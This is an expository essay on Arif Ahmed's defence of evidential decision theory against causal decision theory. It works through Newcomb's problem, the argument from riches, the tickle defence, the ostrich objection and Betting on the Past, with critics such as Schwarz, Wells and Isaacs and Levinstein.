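# Arif Ahmed's defence of evidential decision theory and its bearing on AI agents

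## Who is Arif Ahmed, and what does evidential decision theory say?

Arif Ahmed is a philosopher who spent most of his academic career at the University of Cambridge. He defends evidential decision theory (EDT), a minority view in decision theory, which is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. According to EDT, a rational agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. What matters is what the act is evidence for, and what it causes has no importance of its own. According to the orthodox rival, causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose expected causal effects are best, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. The two rules agree in most of ordinary life, because an act is usually evidence for a good outcome by causing it. The dispute is about cases where an act is evidence for an outcome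 it does not cause.

Ahmed took a first degree in mathematics at Oxford, completed a doctorate in philosophy at Cambridge in 2001 and later took a master's in economics. According to his CV, he taught at Cambridge from 2000, first at Girton College and later at Gonville and Caius, and published his first paper on EDT in 2005. His main works on EDT are the monograph *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), the collection *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), which he edited, and *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), a short book in Cambridge University Press's Elements series. In August 2023 Ahmed, by then a professor, became the first Director for Freedom of Speech and Academic Freedom at the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England. He still held the post in November 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS looking at ways to test if free speech changes are working*.

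### Newcomb's problem and the two formulas

Both rules build on the idea of expected value, which Ahmed introduces in *Evidential Decision Theory* with a horse race. A bettor must stake $1 on Red Cadeaux or Dunaden. The bettor is 75 per cent confident that Red Cadeaux will win and 25 per cent confident that Dunaden will, and values winning the bet on Red Cadeaux at 8, winning the bet on Dunaden at 10 and losing either at 0. The expected value of a bet is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the bettor's confidence in that outcome. This is 6 for Red Cadeaux and 2.5 for Dunaden, so the bettor should back Red Cadeaux. EDT and CDT agree here because a $1 bet neither affects the race nor reveals anything about it.

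They disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would one-box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would two-box. You know all of this except which prediction it made.

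| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, Jack Spencer notes that the story is fantastical but adds that realistic versions might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

EDT gives each act A the value

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

Here O stands for a possible outcome and V(O) for how much the agent wants it. P(O | A) is the agent's credence (its degree of belief, measured as a probability) that O will happen, given that it performs A. The sign Σ means that you multiply P(O | A) by V(O) for every possible outcome and add up the results. Ahmed calls V(A) the "news value" of the act and sums up the theory as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

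Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever way people choose, and let a dollar count as one unit of value. Then:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So an agent who follows EDT takes one box. If the predictor is right with probability r, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × r, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − r) + $1,000. One-boxing is worth more whenever r exceeds 0.5005, so EDT favours it even if the predictor is right only 50.1 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Doubts about whether anything could predict human choices with near certainty therefore do little to resolve the problem.

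CDT uses different weights. In the version from the philosopher David Lewis that Ahmed takes as his target, the value of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

Each K is a causal hypothesis, a full account of how outcomes depend on what the agent does. In Ahmed's presentation, K fixes the chance of every outcome given every available act. V(A & K) is the value of performing A if K is true. P(K) is the agent's credence in K without supposing that any particular act is performed, and this is where the formula differs from EDT's. In Newcomb's problem there are two causal hypotheses: the million is in the box whatever you do, or it is missing whatever you do. If your credence in the first is q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy may affect how much money a follower of CDT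 expects to get, but it doesn't affect which act is better by CDT's standard.

### Two readings of dominance

The quickest argument for two-boxing uses neither formula. It relies on dominance, the principle that you should not choose an act that does worse than another in every relevant state of the world. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so one-boxing appears to violate dominance.

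Both sides agree, though, that dominance reasoning needs some restriction. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass tomorrow's exam or fail it, and that revising would be a waste of an evening in either case, so she should go out. Causalists reject this argument because revising helps to bring about a pass, and evidentialists reject it because a student who revises is more likely to be one who passes. Paul Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, sets out the resulting restrictions. Ahmed holds that dominance reasoning is sound only where the states are evidentially independent of the acts, so that learning what you do would give you no evidence about which state obtains, while causalists require the states to be causally independent of the acts.

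In the student's case both restrictions block the argument, but in Newcomb's problem they give different results. Your choice has no influence on what is in the opaque box, so the causalist may apply dominance, but it is strong evidence about what is in the box, so the evidentialist may not.

Ahmed's book also describes the opposite case. A medieval soldier with thirty florins left can buy armour for tomorrow's battle or get drunk. A predictor has told him that he will be dead by the end of the day, and such predictions come true 99 per cent of the time whether or not the soldier wears armour. Armour still causally protects people, but buying it is no evidence of survival. On Ahmed's reading, dominance therefore applies and favours drink, since the soldier will have done better to spend the money that way whether he lives or dies. On the causal reading, dominance does not apply, because armour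 can affect whether he lives.

Weirich concludes that an appeal to dominance cannot decisively support two-boxing, and that seems right. Each restriction on the dominance principle is what you would expect from someone who already accepts the corresponding theory. A causalist can still insist that the visible $1,000 is available to take, but they would be repeating their verdict without giving an independent reason for it.

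### The argument from simplicity

If dominance favours neither theory, we need another reason to choose between them, and Ahmed proposes simplicity. EDT requires only an agent's beliefs and desires, while CDT also requires the agent's opinions about what causes what. Ahmed thinks we should leave out those causal opinions unless they lead to better decisions in at least some cases.

Ahmed opens the preface of the 2014 book with the sentence "Causality is a pointless superstition", then explains that he will defend only the word "pointless". He takes for granted that there are causal relations and asks what use believing in them is when making a decision. Much of the argument, he writes, consists of "schemes for extracting money from the people who think" causation matters to choice. The first two chapters set up the rival theories, and the third covers objections to CDT from philosophers who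 themselves think causation matters to choice. In the next three, Ahmed looks for a situation in which causal knowledge helps with decisions: in medicine, economics and psychology; in a deterministic world, where the main example is a wager called Betting on the Past; and in quantum mechanics. In Chapter 7 he returns to Newcomb's problem and endorses the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, that one-boxers end up with more money. Chapter 8 is about whether deliberating agents can treat their own acts as evidence at all. The 2021 Element is gentler. Ahmed says there that his main aim is less to convince readers of EDT than to make vivid what it means, and he does this through the theory's odder recommendations, such as choosing an option that signals good news but does nothing to cause it.

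How much simpler EDT is than CDT depends partly on the framework one starts from. Ahmed begins with the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which an agent's beliefs and desires can be inferred from its preferences among acts. But Savage's theory gives sensible results only if the agent takes the states of the world to be independent of its acts, and preferences alone do not show whether it does. Ahmed therefore moves to a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which starts from a ranking of propositions by how much the agent would prefer each to be true. He adds a relation of equal confidence between propositions. EDT can then be stated in one sentence, as the rule that an agent should choose an option it likes at least as much as every other option. CDT also needs causal hypotheses, which may have to be extremely detailed.

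Wolfgang Schwarz makes two replies on behalf of CDT in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the first of a series of blog posts on the book. One is that the theory doesn't depend on any particular metaphysics of causation. Schwarz prefers to state it in terms of what would happen if you chose A and what would happen if you chose B. You work this out by considering worlds much like the actual one in which you somehow make that choice. He admits that, as a first approximation, "much like" means alike in everything causally independent of the choice, which brings in a causal notion. But this is a rough gloss on a tentative analysis, and he doubts that a better analysis would need that notion.

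Schwarz's other reply concerns complexity. EDT looks simple in Ahmed's setting because the setting starts with an evidential ranking, which orders propositions by how good it would be to learn them. If we start with a causal ranking instead, as James Joyce did in 1999, CDT takes one line and EDT needs the very detailed propositions. "It's a tie," Schwarz writes, though he grants that EDT is conceptually simpler and counts this in its favour.

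The point about complexity seems to me to rebut the claim that CDT is harder to apply. The point about metaphysics is less complete, since it depends on an analysis that Schwarz hopes for but nobody has yet given. Even so, Ahmed could concede both points with little damage to his case. He asks why a deciding agent should care about what its act would bring about when that differs from what the act indicates, and a causalist who talks of "would" in place of "cause" must still answer that question. Schwarz himself notes that most of the book relies on particular cases and not on the metaphysics.

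In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Arvid Sjölander (2026) uses ideas from statistics to examine whether causal knowledge improves decisions. Sjölander argues that philosophers often call one decision theory better than another without saying what "better" means. He defines the best theory as the one that would give the highest average utility if a policy-maker could make everyone in a population follow it, say through education. He then writes both theories in the language of structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes. An agent following EDT chooses the act with the highest expected utility among those who perform it, while an agent following CDT chooses the act that would have the highest expected utility if some outside intervention made everyone perform it. Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if agents have correct models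 of their population and the theory they follow affects their utility only through the acts it leads to.

Newcomb's problem can break the second assumption, because a good predictor may pick up signs of which theory you follow. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction would rise if the policy-maker imposed CDT instead of EDT. Followers of CDT gain the visible $1,000 but lose $1,000,000 × Δ on average, so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. The same ratio produced the 50.05 per cent threshold above, but there it applied to a correlation, which can be strong even when the causal effect Δ is zero. For example, a predictor that works only from people's age, sex and education may be very accurate in the population as it stands, but imposing CDT would not change its predictions. Δ would then be zero, and everyone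 would do $1,000 better under CDT.

This sharpens the question of what kind of predictor to imagine, which most discussions of the problem leave vague, but I doubt that it settles much between Ahmed and his critics. Sjölander, who does not cite Ahmed, measures success by the effects of an intervention, a causal standard that an evidentialist has no reason to accept. The EDT in the theorem also works from population averages, whereas Ahmed's agent conditions on everything it knows about itself. The result for highly accurate predictors need not trouble a causalist either. As Weirich notes, causalists already allow that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem may rationally turn himself into a one-boxer before the prediction. They deny only that one-boxing is rational once the boxes are in place.

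### Can your own act be evidence about the past?

All of this assumes that you can treat your choice as evidence of what the predictor did yesterday. Some philosophers deny that you can. Ahmed traces this denial to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and calls it the Ramsey Thesis. It says that a rational agent, while deliberating, must take the acts he is considering to be "evidentially irrelevant to anything then in his past".

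If the thesis is true, Ahmed's case for one-boxing fails on EDT's own terms. Your credence q that the opaque box is full must then be the same whether you suppose that you one-box or that you two-box. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing at $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, exactly as CDT does. Under both theories, you would do better to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

A related dispute concerns act credences, an agent's credences about which act they will perform. The usual definition of P(O | A) is P(O & A) divided by P(A), and P(A) is an act credence. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that an agent can have act credences while still deliberating, a position known by the slogan "Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction". Ahmed and Joyce are among those who disagree. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, by Yang Liu and Huw Price, treats part of the dispute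 as terminological, because it depends on whether an intention counts as a special kind of belief. Liu and Price put more weight on a point Joyce also accepts, that while deliberating, an agent may ignore any evidence about what they are likely to do.

This dispute is separate from the Ramsey Thesis. You might have no opinion about whether you will one-box and still be sure that, if you do, the million is there. An evidentialist who treats such conditional credences as basic, rather than defining them as ratios of unconditional credences, has what EDT needs for Newcomb's problem. Ahmed could therefore give up act credences, though it would be awkward for him, but he could not accept the Ramsey Thesis without abandoning his position.

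According to Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?*, the best argument Ahmed finds for the thesis starts from the claim that, when you deliberate, the question of what you will do is the same as the question of what you should do. Facts about the past often have no bearing on what you should do. For example, a gambling addict may know that she has usually given in to temptation, but this is no reason to give in tonight. So those facts can have no bearing, for her, on what she will do either. Ahmed answers that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention. Only the intention should be independent of her record; she can base the prediction on it, as with any other forecast.

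Schwarz is unsure about this diagnosis but thinks the argument fails anyway. At the start of deliberation, your beliefs about what you will do rest partly on your past and are not yet beliefs about what you should do. Even at the end, your beliefs about the two coincide only if you are confident that you are rational. He adds that decision theory requires much less than the addict's case suggests. It requires only that a *hypothesis* about the past, such as "the predictor foresaw that I would one-box", should make one-boxing more likely, even though it gives you no reason to one-box.

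Ahmed also objects to the thesis more generally, because of his view of what people are. He discusses it under the heading of "dualism" in the 2014 book, and in the 2021 Element he writes that your decision-making processes are as open to outside influence as your digestive processes. If deliberation is a natural process with earlier causes, those causes can leave traces that a predictor can read. An observer who knew about the traces would treat your choice as evidence about them. You know everything the observer knows about the set-up, so it is hard to see why you should have to ignore the connection merely because the choice is yours. Requiring you to ignore it means treating the deliberating self as something that acts on the world from outside.

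This is a strong reason to reject the Ramsey Thesis, but it may not be a reason to prefer EDT. Ahmed says that only EDT "fully accommodates" the fact that our choices are part of nature, but Weirich points out that CDT is not committed to the Ramsey Thesis. A follower of CDT can agree that two-boxing is terrible news about the opaque box and that her choice has causes like everything else, and deny only that the news should guide her. Schwarz, for example, shares Ahmed's view that decision-makers should see themselves as part of the natural world and finds the Ramsey Thesis unmotivated, but says that he would take both boxes.

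## Does following evidential decision theory pay off?

Even if your choice can be evidence about the past, it doesn't follow that you should choose by that evidence. Ahmed's main argument that you should is that one-boxers can ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, and everyone knows this before choosing.

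### The argument from riches

In Ahmed's 2014 book the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The average return to one-boxing is higher than the average return to two-boxing.
2. Everyone, causalists included, can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.
5. So CDT gives the wrong advice.

If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Nobody disputes the first two steps of the argument, but the last step infers that an act is irrational from its lower expected return. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Ian Wells (2019) points out that an act's "expected return" is just its value according to EDT, so a causalist has no reason to accept that inference. Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. Followers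 of EDT end up richer, and the proposed explanation is that they choose well.

Causalists have a different explanation. According to Weirich, they think circumstances can reward irrationality, and do so in Newcomb's problem. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), says that two-boxers never have a choice between taking the million and leaving it, because it is either already in the box or it isn't. Wells illustrates the point with a game called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and gets rich, despite leaving $1,000 behind each time. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and stays poor, despite taking all the money available.

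Bluecomb shows that the people who end up richer don't always make better choices, but it is an imperfect parallel to Newcomb's problem. Green knows his eye colour, and green-eyed people who take one box nearly always leave with nothing. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, the players don't know which group they belong to until they choose, and those who take one box nearly always get the million.

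Ahmed concedes that taking both boxes would bring in more money than taking only the opaque one, whatever the opaque box contains, but he says that this "looks beside the point". Schwarz argues in *Why ain'cha rich?*, another post in his series on the book, that it is the whole point, because practical rationality means doing the best you can in the situation you face. Gallow makes a similar argument in *Riches and Rationality*. He imagines a two-boxer who concludes that the mark of rationality is how much wealth people create over the long run, regardless of how much they end up with.

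In a later paper, *Frankfurt Cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed attacks the claim that poor two-boxers never had the opportunity to get more. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts on their own initiative while a hidden intervener stands ready to force the same act if they waver. Many philosophers say this person had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who says so cannot also defend two-boxers by saying they had no opportunity to get more. Causalists who reject that view of Frankfurt cases can still use the defence.

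Preston Greene thinks results should matter much more than causalists allow. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, a chapter of Ahmed's 2018 collection, he proposes an experimental approach, in which we see how each theory's followers fare across a range of problems and prefer the theory whose followers do best. This supports Ahmed's premise that riches are relevant, but it doesn't support EDT, whose followers do well in Newcomb's problem but badly in some others. If both boxes are transparent, for example, they take both, and a predictor who foresees this leaves them only $1,000. Greene's standard favours theories that succeed there too, such as functional decision theory (FDT), which tells you to choose the output of your decision procedure that gives the best results, given that the same output occurs wherever the procedure is run or modelled.

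### Yankees v Red Sox

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, describes a game in which followers of EDT are the ones who should have to explain why they aren't rich. The Yankees win 90 per cent of their baseball games against the Red Sox. Before each game, Mary must make one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees | +1 | −2 |
| Back the Red Sox | −1 | +2 |

Just before Mary bets, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win her bet. If she hears that she will win, backing the Yankees is worth 1 and backing the Red Sox is worth 2. If she hears that she will lose, the values are −2 and −1. Mary follows EDT, so she backs the Red Sox every time and averages 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7 per game. Someone who ignored the announcements and always backed the Yankees would average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = +0.7.

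Arntzenius credits the better result to CDT, but only by assuming in a footnote that the causalist has no opinion about which bet he will place. Without that assumption, a causalist who expects to back the Yankees and hears that he will lose should infer that the Red Sox are about to win, and he will want to switch. It is safer to compare Mary with a bettor who doesn't listen when told whether he will win or lose.

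Ahmed and Huw Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, make two objections. One is that the example is subtly incoherent, for reasons that Michael Dummett gave in discussing whether anyone could coherently believe that they affect the past. One possible source of the difficulty is that if Mary hears that she will win and still regards both bets as open, she must think that whichever team she backs will win. That is hard to combine with her belief that the Yankees win nine games in ten however she bets. Another is that some bettors could make a correct announcement impossible. If someone backs the Yankees on hearing "you will win" and the Red Sox on hearing "you will lose", either announcement would turn out false whenever the Red Sox are going to win.

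This limits what Mary can consistently believe while she deliberates, but it doesn't rule out comparing someone who always backs the Red Sox with someone who always backs the Yankees. Their winnings differ, and the predictor can always tell each of them the truth.

Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Ahmed's book explains the mistake with a medical example. Every Monday you can pay for a check-up. People mostly go when they already feel unwell, so 90 per cent of check-ups fall in weeks when the patient is ill, while only 10 per cent of the Mondays without a check-up do. The payoffs are:

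| | Pay for the doctor | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| You turn out to be healthy | 1 | 2 |
| You turn out to be ill | 0 | −1 |

In the whole population, people who have a check-up average 0.1 and people who skip it average 1.7. But suppose you have been fainting all weekend and are nearly certain that you are ill. Those averages are no longer relevant to you. You should compare 0 for going with −1 for skipping, and so you should go. Ahmed thinks the same is true of Mary. If she knows that she will win, for example, she should consider only bets placed by people who know that they will win, and among those the Red Sox bets pay more.

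The analogy fails in one respect, because what Mary hears depends on how she bets, whereas your fainting doesn't depend on whether you are the type to see a doctor. Someone who always bets on the Yankees hears good news before 90 per cent of games, while Mary hears it before only 10 per cent. Ahmed can answer that once Mary hears the announcement, it is too late to change what she hears, and she should do the best she can with what she knows. But this sounds much like the causalist's argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

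Schwarz presses this complaint. For Ahmed, what is "foreseeable" depends on the agent's evidence at the time of choice, and the relevant statistics come from people who share that evidence. Mary does nothing wrong by that standard, but Schwarz says the standard is EDT restated, so the argument from riches assumes its conclusion. He would instead compare people who are alike in everything outside their control, including the contents of the opaque box. In that comparison, two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers. He admits that he can't justify this comparison without begging the question either.

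Ahmed has a reason to compare people by their evidence, since an agent can act on the announcement she has heard but not on the contents of a closed box. Still, a causalist who prefers two-boxing whatever is in the box will feel no need to know the contents. So Ahmed and Price have a good defence of EDT against Arntzenius, but it weakens the argument they wanted to protect, "Why ain'cha rich?", which was appealing because you could count the money without first agreeing on a theory.

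### Equal opportunities

Wells tries to get around the disagreement with a game that gives everyone the same chance of the money. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You must take the box, either free or by paying $3,000, which brings no extra benefit. A predictor has already foreseen which you will do and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor foresaw you taking it free, and off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor foresaw you paying. Otherwise a second coin toss decides whether the light is on. You may look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 not to look.

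Suppose Eva follows EDT, regards the predictor as perfect, and sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor foresaw that she would, and after that prediction the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque. Paying is therefore worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes the box free, the predictor foresaw that, and the cheque is twice as likely as the invoice. Taking it free is worth ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000, or about $2,667, so she pays. She also pays if the light is off, because paying is then worth about −$3,667 and taking the box free is worth about −$4,000.

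Eva can work all this out in advance. The box is worth $1,000 on average, so if she looked at the light and then paid $3,000, she would lose $2,000 on average. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee instead, takes the box free and loses only $1,000 on average. Casey, who follows CDT, looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box free and makes $1,000 on average. A fair coin determined what was in the box, so Casey's better result can't be attributed to better luck.

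Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells has not described any decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer than others with the same opportunities. He identifies four problems that the example could describe and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well in each. Yoaav Isaacs and Benjamin Levinstein reject EDT but accept Ahmed's central criticism in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024). They say Eva and Casey aren't facing the same problem because the two have different expectations about what they will do later. The calculations support this, since Casey would also pay the fee if he expected to pay for the box after seeing the light.

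This reply shows that the comparison isn't as clean as Wells wants. But Eva expects to pay for the box because she follows EDT and knows it. A critic could fairly count the $2,000 against the theory, even if it doesn't prove that any of her choices was wrong.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

An older objection is that EDT gives bad advice in ordinary medical cases. In one example, Susan would enjoy smoking. In her world smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Abstaining wouldn't affect the lesion, so it seems clear that she should smoke. But smoking is evidence of the lesion, so EDT appears to recommend that she abstain.

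Ahmed answers with the tickle defence, which goes back to work by Ellery Eells in the early 1980s. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, Susan can already feel that desire (the "tickle"). The desire is bad news, but acting on it adds nothing to the bad news. Take 1,000 people, of whom 200 have the lesion, with these invented figures:

| | Number of people | Number with the lesion | Share with the lesion |
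|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the desire and smoke | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Feel the desire and abstain | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| No desire, but smoke | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| No desire and abstain | 760 | 38 | 5% |

Overall, 64 per cent of smokers have the lesion, compared with 10 per cent of abstainers. If smoking is worth 10 and having the lesion is worth −1,000, someone who used only these overall figures would value smoking at about −632 and abstaining at about −96. But Susan knows that she feels the desire to smoke, so her chance of having the lesion is 80 per cent whether or not she smokes. Smoking is therefore worth 10 − 800 = −790 to her and abstaining −800, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

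The defence assumes that the lesion leads to smoking only through Susan's present desires and beliefs, and that she knows these well enough for her choice to give her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion. The first assumption fails if the lesion also affects how she reasons or whether she sticks to her decisions. Suppose that, among the 200 people who feel the desire, the lesion is present in 136 of the 150 smokers and 24 of the 50 abstainers. Then Susan's chance of having it is about 91 per cent if she smokes and 48 per cent if she abstains, so EDT recommends abstaining. The second assumption fails if she misjudges how strong her desire is and finds out only by lighting a cigarette.

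With these values, the benefit of smoking is only a hundredth of the harm of the lesion, so EDT recommends abstaining if smoking would raise the chance of the lesion by more than one percentage point. Ahmed's best point is that a lesion or gene that affects choices most plausibly does so through what people want, and people usually have a fair idea of what they want. That makes the objection weak for everyday cases, though it doesn't show that EDT could never give the advice that critics fear.

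Eells thought the tickle defence would also make EDT recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but whether it does depends on how the problem is specified. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Radford Neal (2026) requires that nothing the player knows, including any early inclination towards one box, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her choice, which rules out the tickle defence. A predictor that used only age and birthplace would probably fail this condition, because a player who knew this could work out what it had predicted about her, much as Green can in Bluecomb.

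Ahmed's book describes Newcomb's problem as a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal disagrees, and describes predictors who could use statistical patterns to reach a useful accuracy today. He argues that people who picture such a predictor concretely will see that they should take both boxes. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the player's thoughts. The player might then be the simulation, in which case their choice would help determine whether the box is filled, and CDT, like EDT, would recommend one-boxing.

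If Neal is right, Ahmed can't use the easiest version of his argument, in which the predictor is almost infallible, because evidential and causal decision theory agree about that case. The argument from riches still applies to weaker predictors, since one-boxers average more even when the predictor barely beats chance. Neal's case for two-boxing with weaker predictors rests on causal intuitions about concrete examples, which evidentialists and causalists already disagreed about.

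### Paying not to know

EDT also has odd consequences for gathering information. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which you may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay to choose without looking. If you follow EDT and look, you will take both boxes whatever you see, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this. If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, looking is therefore worth $101,000 to you and not looking is worth $900,000, so you would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking.

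This conflicts with a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, that it is always rational to gather free information before you decide. The usual reasoning is that information lets you choose the best act for each thing you might learn, so it can help but not hurt. In *Don't Look Now* (2019), Ahmed and Bernhard Salow argue that the theorem is not obviously true and may be false. They think the sound advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking is worthwhile only as a way to do that. In the game with the boxes, you would take both whatever you saw, so looking has no such use and only gives you evidence that you are someone who looks and then takes both.

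That defence is reasonable where a later choice is at stake, because the person who pays is protecting herself from a decision she now hopes she won't make. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case with no later choice. They think Lewis was right to complain that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", although they say Newcomb's problem doesn't show this.

John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. He sees a light in each of two rounds. The light is red 90 per cent of the time after tails and 10 per cent of the time after heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. His captors wipe his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

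Paying can't change the coin, but it does change what a red light indicates. Imagine 1,000 prisoners whose coin landed tails and 1,000 whose coin landed heads:

| | Red lights seen after tails | Red lights seen after heads | Share of red lights after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners who never pay | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Prisoners who always pay | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

Given that John sees red, his chance of torture is 90 per cent if he is someone who doesn't pay and 86.7 per cent if he is someone who does. If he dreads torture enough, EDT recommends paying. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar.

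These percentages assume that seeing red *now* gives John more evidence than the fact that he sees red at some point, which a few philosophers deny. To avoid the dispute, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin that makes one round's light bright and the other's dim, so that no experience occurs twice. They get the same two percentages. They also suggest replacing the memory loss with a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike. The tickle defence does not help John, because the evidence comes from his actual choice and not from any desire behind it.

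In his 2021 book, Ahmed argues that a theory is ostrich-like only if it recommends tampering with your beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes you think all is well. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend the pill. They object that John spends money on better news when nothing he cares about will be any better. Half of the prisoners who pay face torture, as do half of those who don't pay, and the payers are a dollar or two poorer.

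This case is harder for Ahmed to answer than Yankees v Red Sox, because his answer there works against him here. He held that the relevant comparison is among choices made on the same evidence. John's evidence is that he is looking at a red light, and among choices made in front of red lights, torture follows less often when the prisoner pays. But if we count prisoners instead of choices, paying achieves nothing. If Ahmed says we should count prisoners, he needs to explain why we shouldn't also count Mary's losses over the whole season.

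## Where does Ahmed think causal decision theory goes wrong?

The argument from riches stalled because the two sides disagree about whom to compare. In much of his 2014 book, Ahmed therefore constructs decision problems in which CDT seems to recommend an act that almost anyone would call wrong, whatever they think about Newcomb's problem.

### Bets on the past and on the laws

The best known of these is Betting on the Past. Alice believes the world is deterministic, so the past and the laws of nature together settle everything she does, but she believes she chooses freely. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

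| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Alice can't affect the past, so CDT uses the same credence in P for both bets. If that credence is p, Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends it. But if Alice takes Bet 1, the past caused her to take it, so P is false and she is certain to lose $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she is certain to win $1.

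In a preprint, *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed rewrites P to avoid the objection that it is partly about Alice's present choice and so within her control. The agent raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2, and P says that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she lowers her hand. Causalists who follow Lewis work out what would have happened if she had chosen differently by imagining a world that matches ours until shortly before the choice, when a "small miracle" breaks a law, perhaps by making one extra neuron fire. The state of the world in 10 million BC stays the same, so P keeps its truth value whichever way she moves her hand.

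According to Weirich, a causalist should treat this case as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. If Alice takes Bet 1 she will lose a dollar, but P is then false, so she would have lost ten dollars with Bet 2. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, leans towards the same view, though he has no strong intuition about the case. He suspects that readers side with Ahmed because they imagine a bookmaker who settles the bet by watching Alice's hand. The payoff would then depend on her act, which she does control, and CDT too would recommend Bet 2. Ahmed responds by dropping the bookmaker and supposing that Alice simply wants P to be true and slightly enjoys raising her hand. That repairs the example but makes its resemblance to Newcomb's problem much clearer, and I doubt it would persuade a committed two-boxer.

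A companion case, Betting on the Laws, is harder to dismiss. You have strong evidence for a deterministic system of laws, S, and you must either affirm or deny it. You want to speak the truth, so surely you should affirm S. But suppose that the past and S together entail that you will affirm. If you had denied S instead, with the past unchanged, S would have been false, so your denial would certainly have been true, whereas an affirmation is only very likely to be true. Now suppose that the past and S entail that you will deny. An affirmation would then certainly be false, while a denial has at least a small chance of being true. Denying S does better on both suppositions, so CDT appears to recommend denying a theory you have strong evidence for.

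Even Schwarz, a two-boxer, shares Ahmed's intuition here and calls this the real challenge. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara traces the trouble to the standard theory of what would have happened if things had gone differently. In a deterministic world, if you had chosen otherwise, either something would have broken the laws or the distant past would have been different. Cian Dorr accepts that the past would have been different, which gives Ahmed's verdict in both cases, but Ahmed objects that a decision theory built on this view no longer deserves the name "causal". Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), suggest either bringing in impossible worlds or redescribing the problem. Schwarz is tempted to say there is no fact about what you should do.

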